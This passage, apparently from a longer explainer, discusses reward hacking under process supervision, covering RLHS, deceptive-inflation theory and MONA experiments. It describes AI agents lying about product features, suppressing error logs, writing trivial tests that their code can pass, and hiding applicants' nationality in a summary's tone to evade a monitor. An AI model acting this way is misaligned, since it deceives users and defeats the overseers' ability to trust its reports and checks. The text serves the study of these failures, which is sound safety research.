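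Some of this shift may not be bias. A case summary leaves things out, and a reviewer could reasonably suspect that a permanent injury resulted from a mistake the summary doesn't mention. Baron and Hershey's gambles don't allow such an inference, so they are clearer evidence of bias, although they are less like professional work.

### Hiding the result

The obvious remedy is to collect ratings before the rater knows the result. For reviews of diagnostic errors, PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, recommends that an independent panel assess the process of care without learning what happened to the patient. For an AI system, blind rating also prevents a successful exploit from raising the scores of the steps that led to it.

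Raters still have to forecast when the result is hidden. A reviewer who doesn't know whether the heart patient survived still has to weigh the 8% risk of death against five more years of life without pain. Hiding the result keeps bad luck from lowering the score, but a rater who is too optimistic about a step, as in the debugging example, still gives it too much credit.

Blind ratings may also rest on something other than an explicit forecast. In *Appropriateness of Care*, a study published by RAND, eight physicians considered endarterectomy, an operation that clears a blocked artery. They rated how appropriate it was for 45 kinds of patients and estimated the chance of outcomes such as a stroke within a year, with and without surgery. The researchers then used each physician's estimates to calculate how appropriate the operation should be.

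The two sets of ratings showed statistically significant agreement for only two of the eight physicians, with correlations ranging from 0.45 down to −0.38. One cause was that physicians expected seriously ill patients to do badly with or without the operation, so surgery seemed to make little difference in the calculation. The physicians' overall ratings followed the clinical details much more consistently than their outcome estimates did.

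This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a rater estimates the chances and reports the difference. Physicians may instead recognize patients for whom their profession considers surgery appropriate. Or they may forecast well but be unable to put the forecast in numbers. Developers therefore can't learn why a rater approved a step just by asking for a probability of success.

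### When forecasts deserve trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to explain why some experts judge well without calculating and others don't. Kahneman had documented errors of judgment, while Klein had studied skilled professionals such as firefighters. The firefighting commanders Klein studied usually considered a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. A step rater does something similar when judging a proposed action.

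Kahneman and Klein agree on two conditions for trusting such a judgment:

- The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next.
- The person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could recognize dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders fail the first condition, because the price of a stock already reflects any public information that would predict it. Experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. The environment can be uncertain, however. Poker players can learn which bets are favorable even though they will lose some of them.

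A later review, Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, describes a consensus that expertise emerges only under identifiable conditions. These conditions concern the task more than the person. Kahneman and Klein note that auditors can be skilled at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. Likewise, a programmer might reliably judge a bug fix, whose effect a test shows within minutes, but not a software design whose problems appear two years later.

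The rater's confidence is a poor guide to which case applies. People feel confident when the information in front of them is consistent, even if there is little of it or it repeats itself. Kahneman and Klein recommend looking instead at the environment and the person's history of learning it. For step ratings, this means asking how often the rater has seen what happened after similar steps. Reviewers of research seldom see this.

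Raters are also inconsistent, and training a model on their judgments may help. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose 861 patients from personality tests. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician, because it weighed the same evidence the same way every time. A process reward model trained on human ratings could improve on its raters for the same reason, but it would copy any mistake they share.

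If skilled judgment comes from practice with feedback, raters learn to judge steps from the outcomes of earlier work. Process supervision therefore still uses outcomes, but mostly from the rater's past instead of from the task being rated. This matters for reward hacking because an AI system can corrupt the measurement of its own task, but it can't change what a programmer rating its steps learned from ten years of fixing bugs.

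People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm his hunches, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, so experience made him more confident.

A similar problem could arise if developers train raters by showing them how the system's own tasks turned out. Suppose an agent sometimes makes its tests pass by weakening them, and the raters see only that the tests passed. They would learn to treat the steps that led to the weakened tests as signs of good work, and would start approving such steps in advance. The raters still wouldn't know a task's result when they rated its steps, but they would have learned to forecast a measure that the agent had already corrupted.

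## When the system being rated can influence the forecast

A nurse can learn the signs of an infection because the infection doesn't change its signs in response to her judgments. An AI system in training does change in response to its raters, and it often supplies much of the information they use. In the debugging example, an agent raised its score by hiding an error message. Any rating that is a forecast is open to this, because it has two parts:

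rating = true value of the step + error in the rater's forecast

Training can't separate the two terms, so a system can learn to mislead its raters without intending to. The second term is often easier to raise, since one confident sentence may be enough. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimizes for it.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a store's AI assistant about three sets, none of which has it. Buying a suitable set is worth 1, buying the wrong one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant answers honestly, the shopper buys nothing. If it claims that set C has 8K, the shopper becomes 95% sure that it does, buys it, and expects a value of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. A rating collected at the end of the conversation will therefore be higher for the false claim, although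 the purchase is actually worth −1.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, described this mechanism formally and proposed a remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. They compared it with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's judgments of its outputs. Their two central quantities are averages of the same thing over different beliefs:

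foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

- *s* is the state of the world when the conversation ends, including facts the user doesn't know, such as which sets have 8K.
- *z* is the user's state of mind after the conversation.
- EU(s, z) is the utility the user can expect if the world is in state *s* and the user acts as someone in state of mind *z* would.
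- b(s | z) is the user's belief about the world.
- P(s | w) is the belief of a world model, a separate predictor of what will happen, which has information *w*.

The conversation affects the foresight value through both what the user does and what the user expects to follow, but it affects the hindsight value only through what the user does. An assistant can therefore raise the hindsight value by leading the user to a better purchase, as a good adviser should, but not by making a bad purchase sound better.

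In the television example, a world model that uses the product data gives the false claim a hindsight value of −1, below the 0 for the honest answer. A less accurate world model might assign a 30% chance to set C having 8K. The false claim would then be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, still below 0. A world model would rate the false claim above the honest answer only if it assigned a chance above 50%, and nothing the assistant tells the shopper can change that percentage.

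When the world model is a language model, this independence holds only if the developers keep the conversation out of its prompt. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant then has no incentive to distort the world model's predictions. But the assistant could still benefit from mistakes already in them, for instance by steering shoppers toward a product that the world model overrates.

The rater also has to see far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues show that if the rater sees N steps of consequences, the unseen remainder can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

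γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when the rater sees no consequences, as in ordinary RLHF. It falls to 1.1 after 20 steps and to 0.05 after 50.

### Three kinds of advice

The researchers tested the idea on chatbots that help people choose products in an online store, restaurants or online courses. Each user chose one of three options or rejected them all. The chatbot could see each option's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified, while the user had to ask about the features. The user had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions also wanted the lowest price.

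The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the user, who made the choice and gave feedback, and the world model, which supplied the consequences. For each setting, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons, in which the simulated user said which of two chatbots gave better service. Under immediate feedback, the simulated user answered right after the conversation. Under partial hindsight, it first learned whether its choice met the requirement, and under oracle hindsight it received the full information.

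The measure of true utility was 0 for choosing nothing and −1 for choosing an option that lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77. The researchers rescaled satisfaction ratings from the usual 1-to-5 scale to a range of −1 to 1.

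The table shows the store results for Llama-2-7B. The researchers used two training algorithms, PPO and DPO. PPO scores new replies with a reward model during training, while DPO trains directly on the collected comparisons.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
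| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. No choice can have a utility below −1 and every suitable choice scores above 0, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed. Nearly all of them gave the service 5 out of 5. They were told to give that score only for accurate information, but they couldn't check whether the information was accurate. With partial hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together. When Llama-3-8B was trained on restaurants and courses, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight improved utility.

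PPO did more damage than DPO under immediate feedback, perhaps because it keeps generating new replies and so has more chances to find ones that mislead the rater.

A chatbot trained with partial hindsight could still mislead customers about products they didn't buy. Asked for the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, it recommended one at $950 and called it the only suitable option, although another suitable one cost $770. The customer learned that the purchased dishwasher had adjustable racks but learned nothing about the others, so the omission didn't lower the chatbot's rating. Hindsight removes the incentive to mislead about consequences only when the rater sees them.

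### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with help from Llama-3-8B, trained with either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Each person saw one of ten shopping scenarios and could ask about the required feature and the price. The researchers had generated the chatbot's replies in advance. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement and chose to keep or return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

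| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the second stage (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned the purchase) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Right after the decision, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, though one was much worse for them. These first ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but they did for the other. Nobody was spending their own money, and the whole session took about five minutes, so people might be more careful with a real purchase.

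### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater may also lack information about the past. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied this problem mathematically. The AI system knows the full sequence of states *s*, which has true value G(s), but the rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log. From the observation, the rater forms a belief about which sequences could have produced it, and judges the work by the average value of those sequences:

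G_obs(s) = average of G(s′), with s′ drawn from the rater's belief given O(s)

Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as if they reflected G, so with enough data it trains the system to maximize G_obs, which is how good the work looks. The gap between the two has two parts. The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which the work looks better than it is, and the underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which it looks worse. On average, for any policy,

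apparent value = true value + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose RLHF prefers a policy that is truly worse than the best policy. Its apparent value is higher and its true value lower, so E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger than for the best policy. Either E⁺ is higher, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is lower, which they call overjustification because the system sacrifices true value to look less bad. Their theorem states that at least one of these must happen whenever the same events always produce the same observation.

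In one example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, software for computing on graphics chips. Installing both is worth 11 points, installing only the drivers is worth 1, and a failed CUDA installation that appears in the log is worth −4. The agent can also add an instruction that suppresses error messages. A failure hidden this way is worth −4 − *r*, where *r* is how much the rater dislikes concealment.

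A log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean that the agent stopped after the drivers or that it hid a failure. If the rater gives the second explanation a probability *p*, the silent log looks worth 1 − p(5 + r). Hiding a failure pays whenever this exceeds −4, or

p < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, honest logging is the better strategy for the agent only if the rater is more than 83% sure of a cover-up. A short optimization horizon doesn't help either, because the agent conceals the failure in the same step that would have revealed it.

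For overjustification, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. A normal NumPy installation adds nothing to the log if it succeeds. The agent can choose to produce a long log instead, which the rater dislikes reading, or skip NumPy entirely. Python alone is worth 1 point, both together 6, and a failed NumPy installation brings the total to 0. Suppose that the installation succeeds 90% of the time and that the long log costs 1 point. The result depends on how strongly the rater believes that a log without any mention of NumPy means success:

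| Agent's choice | True value | Apparent value if the rater is 50% sure | Apparent value if the rater is 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy normally | 5.4 | 3.15 | 4.95 |
| Install NumPy with a long log | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 1.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

The agent learns to produce long logs if the rater is skeptical, which is called overjustification, and to skip the work if the rater is trusting, which is called deceptive inflation. The normal installation never looks best to either rater, because a success leaves nothing in the log and so looks the same as skipping the work, while an occasional failure does show up.

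Lang and colleagues also tried telling the training algorithm what the rater believes. In four test cases of this kind, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the informed version found it in three, once by luck. This method can't always work because some differences are invisible to the rater. For example, a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not error messages were suppressed, so the rater's choices can't reveal which version the rater prefers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that developers would have to specify the rater's possible beliefs by hand, which isn't practical for open-ended work. They instead train a second model to read the agent's full record and report deception.

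Unlike the rater of the CUDA log, who is missing a fact about the past, the television shopper is wrong about the future. Lang and colleagues also leave out systems that report their own results to the rater, such as an asset manager that assures clients their money is growing when it isn't. Many agents end a task with a report of what they did, so their raters can be missing facts about the past and also be wrong about the future.

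### Limits of the evidence

Some later work supports the same mechanism. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF on the store task. False claims that a product had the requested feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the chatbot's data showed that the feature was missing, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the data did not specify whether the product had it. The model's internal estimates of the truth changed much less than its claims. But the same research group reused its earlier models, so this isn't an independent replication.

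*RLHS* has less support than its results may suggest, because its training feedback came from a language model that the researchers compared with people in only ten scenarios. The majority of 30 people agreed with the model's preference in all ten, but this would happen about a third of the time even if the true rate of agreement were 90%. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that simulated users trained on real conversations reproduce people's feedback much better than models that are only prompted, as the one in *RLHS* was.

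Hindsight was also easy to simulate in the store, because the outcome depended mainly on a table of product features. Even so, using a weaker world model lowered utility from 0.18 to 0.12. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss the consequences of long, multi-stage processes. To simulate the effects of a software design after two years, the world model would need the foresight that the rater lacks.

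A world model can also lose accuracy in training. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, started with a language model that predicted the results of a simulated robot's pushes. Its estimates of the probability of an accident were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. They then trained it on truthful comparisons, in which a judge chose whichever of two possible outcomes was closer to what had happened. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in any simulated version of the situation, because an outcome can win comparisons by resembling the real one even if it never happens. The experiment covered only one task, and a training formula that took the judge's rule into account avoided the problem.

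Finally, the simulated users in *RLHS* rated whole conversations, each followed by one decision. An agent's task may have hundreds of steps, and simulating the consequences of one step means simulating what the agent does next. A rating of that step would then include credit for later steps, which could make multi-step reward hacking possible again.

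## What approval may depend on

Showing a rater the consequences of a step can bring back multi-step reward hacking, so developers need a rule for which consequences a rating may reflect. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose the most developed rule in *MONA*, which describes a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because training adjusts each step using only that step's own reward. The approval is non-myopic because the reward includes a judgment of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The rater may base that judgment on predictions of what will happen later, but not on what actually happens.

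MONA relies on step ratings being forecasts. In a post introducing the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say the aim is to train agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict. An agent trained this way can still carry out a long plan, but training reinforces the plan's early steps only if a person expected them to help.

### One step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with every later reward. At step i, it looks for the behavior that maximizes the expected value of

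rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … until the task ends

where rᵢ is the reward for step i and γ is the discount factor. MONA keeps only two terms, both about the current step:

instantaneous reward(sᵢ, aᵢ) + approval(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The instantaneous reward is what the environment returns for this step, such as the share of tests a piece of code passes. Approval is the rater's judgment of how useful the step is. Filan (2025), introducing a podcast interview with Lindner, calls it "a human's sense of whether those actions are generally good". A step's reward may therefore reflect its own observed result but not the observed results of later steps.

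When the debugging agent writes a test that reproduces the bug, it hasn't fixed anything yet, so the instantaneous reward is zero. The test's only reward is the rater's estimate of how much it will contribute. When the agent later fixes the bug, the reward for that is credited only to the fix.

To train language models this way, Farquhar and colleagues split each recorded attempt into single steps, added approval to the reward where the environment didn't already include it, and ran a standard training algorithm on the steps. They also define a middle setting, where the agent is optimized over a chosen number of steps and approval replaces the rewards from later steps. A longer horizon generally makes the agent more capable but also gives it more opportunity for multi-step hacks.

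Approval can be set equal to the final reward expected if a particular expert took over after the step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on this approval does at least as well as the expert, even though the training is short-sighted, so the agent is optimal if the expert is. For example, if the expert would succeed 60% of the time after their usual step and 70% of the time after a different one, the agent learns to take the different one. It can make such an improvement at every step.

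However, these proofs measure success by the task's own reward. If that reward has a loophole, an optimal expert uses it, and approval based on the expert's expected results teaches the agent to use it too.

### The incentives that remain

Farquhar and colleagues show what MONA changes with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from each event to the events it affects. An agent has a control incentive over something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training counts toward the action.

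Under ordinary training, each action can affect every later reward through the states that follow, so the agent has an incentive to control all of those states and rewards. Under MONA, training counts only the instantaneous reward and the approval for the current step, so the agent has an incentive to control those two and the state that the rater judges, but not any later state or reward.

An agent might use the third step of a task to win the rater's confidence, so that the rater will approve the ninth step with little scrutiny. Ordinary training reinforces the third step with the reward for the ninth, while MONA rewards the third step only according to what the rater thought of it at the time.

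The agent can still influence the rater's approval, and it gains from any step that looks better than it is. The television assistant claimed in a single sentence that set C had 8K resolution. If the shopper's rating served as approval, MONA would reinforce that lie just as standard RLHF does. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not help with hacks that fit into a single step. They advise developers to make a step no larger than the rater can evaluate accurately, and they argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect than multi-step ones. They expect step size could become a severe constraint because a strongly superhuman agent might do serious damage in a very short step.

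The theorem also describes incentives and doesn't guarantee behavior. An agent might take the first step of a hack because that step happened to look good, and then find the rest of the hack within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a search for hacks, but they can't prove that it won't happen. Longer horizons don't always earn more reward, either. In a small decision problem they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead collects 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead collects −91.

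The result depends on the diagram having no arrow from later states to the approval for an earlier step. If a rater waits to see how the task ends before scoring the third step, the diagram gains that arrow. The third step can then affect its own reward through the later states, so the agent again has an incentive to control those states.

### Two tasks with a loophole

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on tasks whose reward had a known loophole. They gave the ordinary agent and the MONA agent identical scores, so the two differed only in whether later rewards flowed back to earlier steps. In both language tasks, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model.

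In the first task, the agent wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned a reward if the code passed those tests. A separate model graded whether each test was valid and correct, but not how much of the problem the tests covered. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write easy tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. This code earned a high measured reward but did badly on tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward and wrote better code, because training did not apply the reward for passing tests to the step in which it wrote them.

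The model already knew how to solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement through training. They believe this instruction affected what the model tried during training, so the result may not carry over to an agent doing its best.

The second task was a loan decision in two steps. The agent first summarized an application, and a monitoring model penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. Then the agent accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only its own summary. The researchers generated the applications so that accepting everyone whose income exceeded their expenses would be right 70% of the time, while accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones would always be right. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

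The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants. For the same income and expenses, it praised a low ratio of debt to income in one summary and warned of "very little disposable income" in the other. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

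In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid the information in the tone of the summary. The monitor was therefore not the reason for the hiding. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

Another task, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to collude. The bidders often tried collusion but eventually settled into the same competitive bidding as under MONA, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

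### Six ways to build approval

In the loan task, approval came from a monitor with one narrow rule. A rater of open-ended work needs a way to estimate how useful a step will be. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways, roughly from safest to least safe. The more approval depends on the outcome the agent achieves, the higher the measured reward tends to be and the weaker the protection.

1. The rater predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step, and approves the step if it would help them. The agent can gain only by misrepresenting the step, for instance by describing a risky change as routine. This is one of the safest options and the most restrictive, because the rater must be able to complete the whole plan.

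2. The rater predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. Judging a plan is easier than carrying it out, so the agent can surpass the rater's own skill. But it can also profit from a rater who believes too readily that it will do the later steps well. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and they built the approval in their main experiments this way.

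3. The rater passes the question to a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. The agent can then exploit anything the predictor notices and the rater doesn't. In the loan task, traders might spot the nationality hidden in a summary, correctly predict a high reward and drive up the price. The rater would approve the summary without knowing why it was going to succeed.

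4. The rater finishes the task in an accurate simulator, or in reality, and bases approval on the result. This rules out hacks that the rater is very unlikely to complete. But the agent gains by setting up a hack and nudging the rater into completing it unawares.

5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the rater scores the step by what happens. If the simulator were perfect, the agent could exploit everything it can exploit under ordinary training. Real simulators leave things out, and the agent has no incentive to use a feature of the world that the simulator lacks, which prevents some hacks.

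6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the rater works out from the final reward how much credit each step deserves. This repeats the calculation that ordinary training performs, so MONA gives no protection at all.

The fourth method sounds safe because the system that finishes the task isn't being trained, so it can't learn a secret code with the system that is. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of it in the loan task. A frozen model, one that training did not change, read each summary and made the loan decision. The result of that decision became the approval for the summary.

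Even with one-step training, the agent again made hidden use of nationality. It learned to write the summary in a tone that led the frozen model to the right answer, and changing the nationality on the application again changed the decision. The frozen model had not been told or trained to use nationality, but it reacted to a discouraging summary as any reader would.

In a further test, the researchers found two versions of this hack. While training an agent in the ordinary way, they also gave its summaries to a frozen model and compared that model's decisions with the agent's. Early in training, the frozen model did almost as well as the agent, so the hack worked on any reader. Later, the agent did much better, because it had learned to pick up hints in its own summaries that the frozen model missed. Replacing the agent with a frozen model in the second step prevents the later version, which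 depends on the agent coordinating with itself, but not the earlier one.

Banning observed outcomes isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. In the prediction market case, approval depends only on predictions, but the hack is still approved because the approval reflects information about success that the rater can't explain. As predictions improve, approval gets closer to each step's true value under the measured reward, and a short horizon stops protecting against that reward's loopholes.

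MONA's protection against reward hacking depends on the rater having limits. A hack earns no approval if the rater can't see how it would lead to a higher reward. But the rater also won't reward good steps that nobody foresaw, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, which surprised expert Go players.

### How good the forecast has to be

In both language tasks, approval was designed to predict the final result poorly. The test grader ignored coverage, and the loan monitor checked for little besides nationality. The MONA agents still learned the tasks, but each task had only two steps, and the second step had its own informative reward.

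Farquhar and colleagues varied the quality of the forecast in a simulated grid called Camera Dropbox. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points for every move. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so the designers intend the agent to push in only one. The hack is to block the camera with a box first and then push in both. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so only training that accounts for rewards several steps ahead would reinforce it.

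To calculate the approval score, the researchers first found the best behavior under a corrected reward, which gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 point for each further box. The approval score for each position was the value this behavior would achieve from there. They then added random noise to imitate a worse forecaster, and varied the optimization horizon from one step to the full 50.

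With perfect approval, the one-step agent pushed in one box and stopped, while agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, the one-step agent failed the task more often, but a somewhat longer horizon made up for this. Even when the noise was large, some horizon length gave strong performance without any hacking. The researchers could see where hacking began in this grid, but in a task whose hacks nobody can recognize, a developer would not know when to stop lengthening the horizon.

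Agents given no approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they avoided hacking better than agents given approval so noisy that a typical error was nearly as large as the reward for a box.

MONA can remove a hack that an agent has already learned, as well as prevent one. The researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to push in one box instead. This took about as long as training an agent to do so from scratch. The result suggests that MONA changes which behavior is rewarded, and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the hack.

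However, the researchers got the perfect forecast from a solution they already had. Random noise is also easier to handle than human error. A person's mistakes tend to lean in the same direction, and an agent that communicates with the rater can cause them, whereas no action in the grid could make the noise more favorable.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, tried replacing the ideal forecast with a learned one. He first compared the two original agents using result files that the MONA team had released. He then trained two simple classifiers on sampled moves, one to estimate the probability that a move belonged to the intended behavior and the other to estimate the probability that it belonged to the hack. Approval was the first probability minus the second.

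| Agent | Training steps | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (released results) | about 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval (released results) | about 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm what the released files contain, but they don't replicate the experiment, because Heath did not repeat the long training runs. In the third row, the agent had about 1/600 of the original training. It never hacked, but it failed the task about 88% of the time. Blocking the camera and then delivering two boxes takes more skill than delivering one, so an agent that rarely delivers one has little chance to show whether it would hack. Heath makes the same point, and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach any coherent behavior.

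Longer training could raise the share of intended behavior or bring the hack back. Most of Heath's settings had only one run, so chance may explain some of the differences between them. One of his classifiers learned from examples of the hack. MONA is meant for cases in which the rater can't recognize the hack, so success with that classifier's approval score would not show that MONA works in those cases.

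### Foresight against hindsight

*RLHS*, the study of shopping chatbots, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its chatbots misled customers when raters gave feedback before the consequences, and improved when raters saw simulated consequences. Farquhar and colleagues respond that *RLHS* deals with sycophancy, in which a system tells people what they want to hear, and that this is a single-step hack. Hindsight feedback risks multi-step hacks, and they cite the frozen-model experiment as an example. For future superhuman systems, they think it safer to collect foresight feedback and address single-step hacks in other ways, such as scalable oversight, which gives raters help, often from AI, in judging work they could not judge alone.

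Both findings can be true because the two experiments had different weak points. In the store, the measure of success was sound, since a customer who needed an 8K television and bought a different one was worse off, and the chatbot could not change that. The customer's forecast was the weak point, and hindsight replaced it with what actually happened. In the loan task, the rater's narrow rule was adequate, but the measure of success rewarded decisions that matched nationality. Basing approval on the result therefore rewarded the agent for hinting at nationality in its summary. If the labels had depended only on income and expenses, those hints would have gained the agent nothing, even with the frozen model deciding.

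Hindsight is therefore safest when developers trust the outcome measure more than the rater's forecast and the agent can't influence that measure. Long agent tasks often meet neither condition. The agent may write the tests that measure its success, as in the programming task, and simulated hindsight over many steps amounts to the fifth of the six methods.

Some of the information that hindsight provided in the store example was available before the purchase. Set C already lacked 8K resolution, and a rater with the product table could have rejected the false claim immediately. Checking the claims in an agent's step gives the rater facts about the present, so the approval still doesn't depend on later states. A rater who checked every claim this way could correct much of the error that *RLHS* found without seeing any consequences. This doesn't help when the misleading claim is about the future,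 such as a promise that a software design will be easy to maintain.

Neither paper tested the problem that the other studied. *RLHS* had no task in which the agent could prepare a hack several steps ahead, and the MONA experiments had no rater whom the agent could deceive in conversation. Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight more because of what they expect of future systems than because of a comparison between the methods.

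### Whether one-step training is worth its cost

Farquhar and colleagues also cite Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who questioned the value of myopic optimization in 2020. One of his reasons was that a model trained one step at a time may still learn to plan ahead. If approval goes to steps that serve a long-term result, a model can predict approval best by working out what leads to that result.

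Defenders of the method mostly accept this. They claim that one-step training affects which plans earn reward, however the model reasons when choosing its steps. The training was never likely to produce a model that doesn't think ahead.

Another objection is mathematical. For any approval score M, there is an ordinary reward that makes the same behavior optimal:

reward(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (highest M available in s′)

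If a step has an approval of 0.6 and the best step after it has an approval of 0.9, the first step's equivalent reward is −0.3 without discounting. An agent that plans ahead adds the 0.9 still to come, for a total of 0.6. The same is true at every step, so an agent trained on these rewards over the whole task ranks its options exactly as M does. Critics conclude that a well-chosen reward could provide everything that one-step training does.

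The equation assumes that the agent can't influence the scores. If it can raise a later score by deceiving the rater, an agent trained over the whole task learns to work toward that opportunity, while a one-step agent gets no credit for setting it up. Defenders also point out that designers normally write a simple reward for the result rather than deriving one from approval, and a small error in that reward can make an extreme plan score highest. A small error in approval is less likely to have this effect, because someone would have to approve each step of the plan.

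Critics argue that to train a capable agent, the rater has to score each step by its contribution to the result, so a rater who correctly predicts that acquiring more power would help will approve of acquiring it. The disagreement is about whether people can judge a step by anything other than its expected consequences. The RAND study of surgery suggests that they can, at least in a profession with established standards, since most of the physicians' ratings did not follow from their own estimates of what would happen to the patient. Raters would have no such standards for judging an agent that does something no profession has done before.

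Manipulation raises a similar problem. Suppose an agent writes a long investment proposal one page at a time and plans a final page that would persuade any reader. To judge the first page, the rater has to imagine where the proposal is going. If they imagine it in enough detail to judge the plan, the imagined argument may persuade them too. If they imagine it only vaguely, the final page can't persuade them, but they also can't reward plans whose success depends on details, which includes most engineering plans. No experiment has tested this. The loan monitor did not have to imagine anything, and the approval in Camera Dropbox came from a finished calculation.

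The last objection is that MONA takes more work. Under ordinary training, a developer only has to recognize a good result, and the training algorithm works out which steps led to it. Under MONA, someone has to judge the value of each step in advance, which is harder, and the rater may need to know more than the agent does. When results take decades to arrive, someone has to forecast anyway, and it may be better for a trusted person to do it than the agent. When a task ends in an hour, forecasting is extra work. A developer can avoid it by waiting for the result before assigning approval, but this brings back the incentive that MONA removes.

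Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of that time, and that developers should first improve their monitoring for reward hacking. They recommended considering MONA when a safety property is so important that even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and no monitor can reliably catch them.

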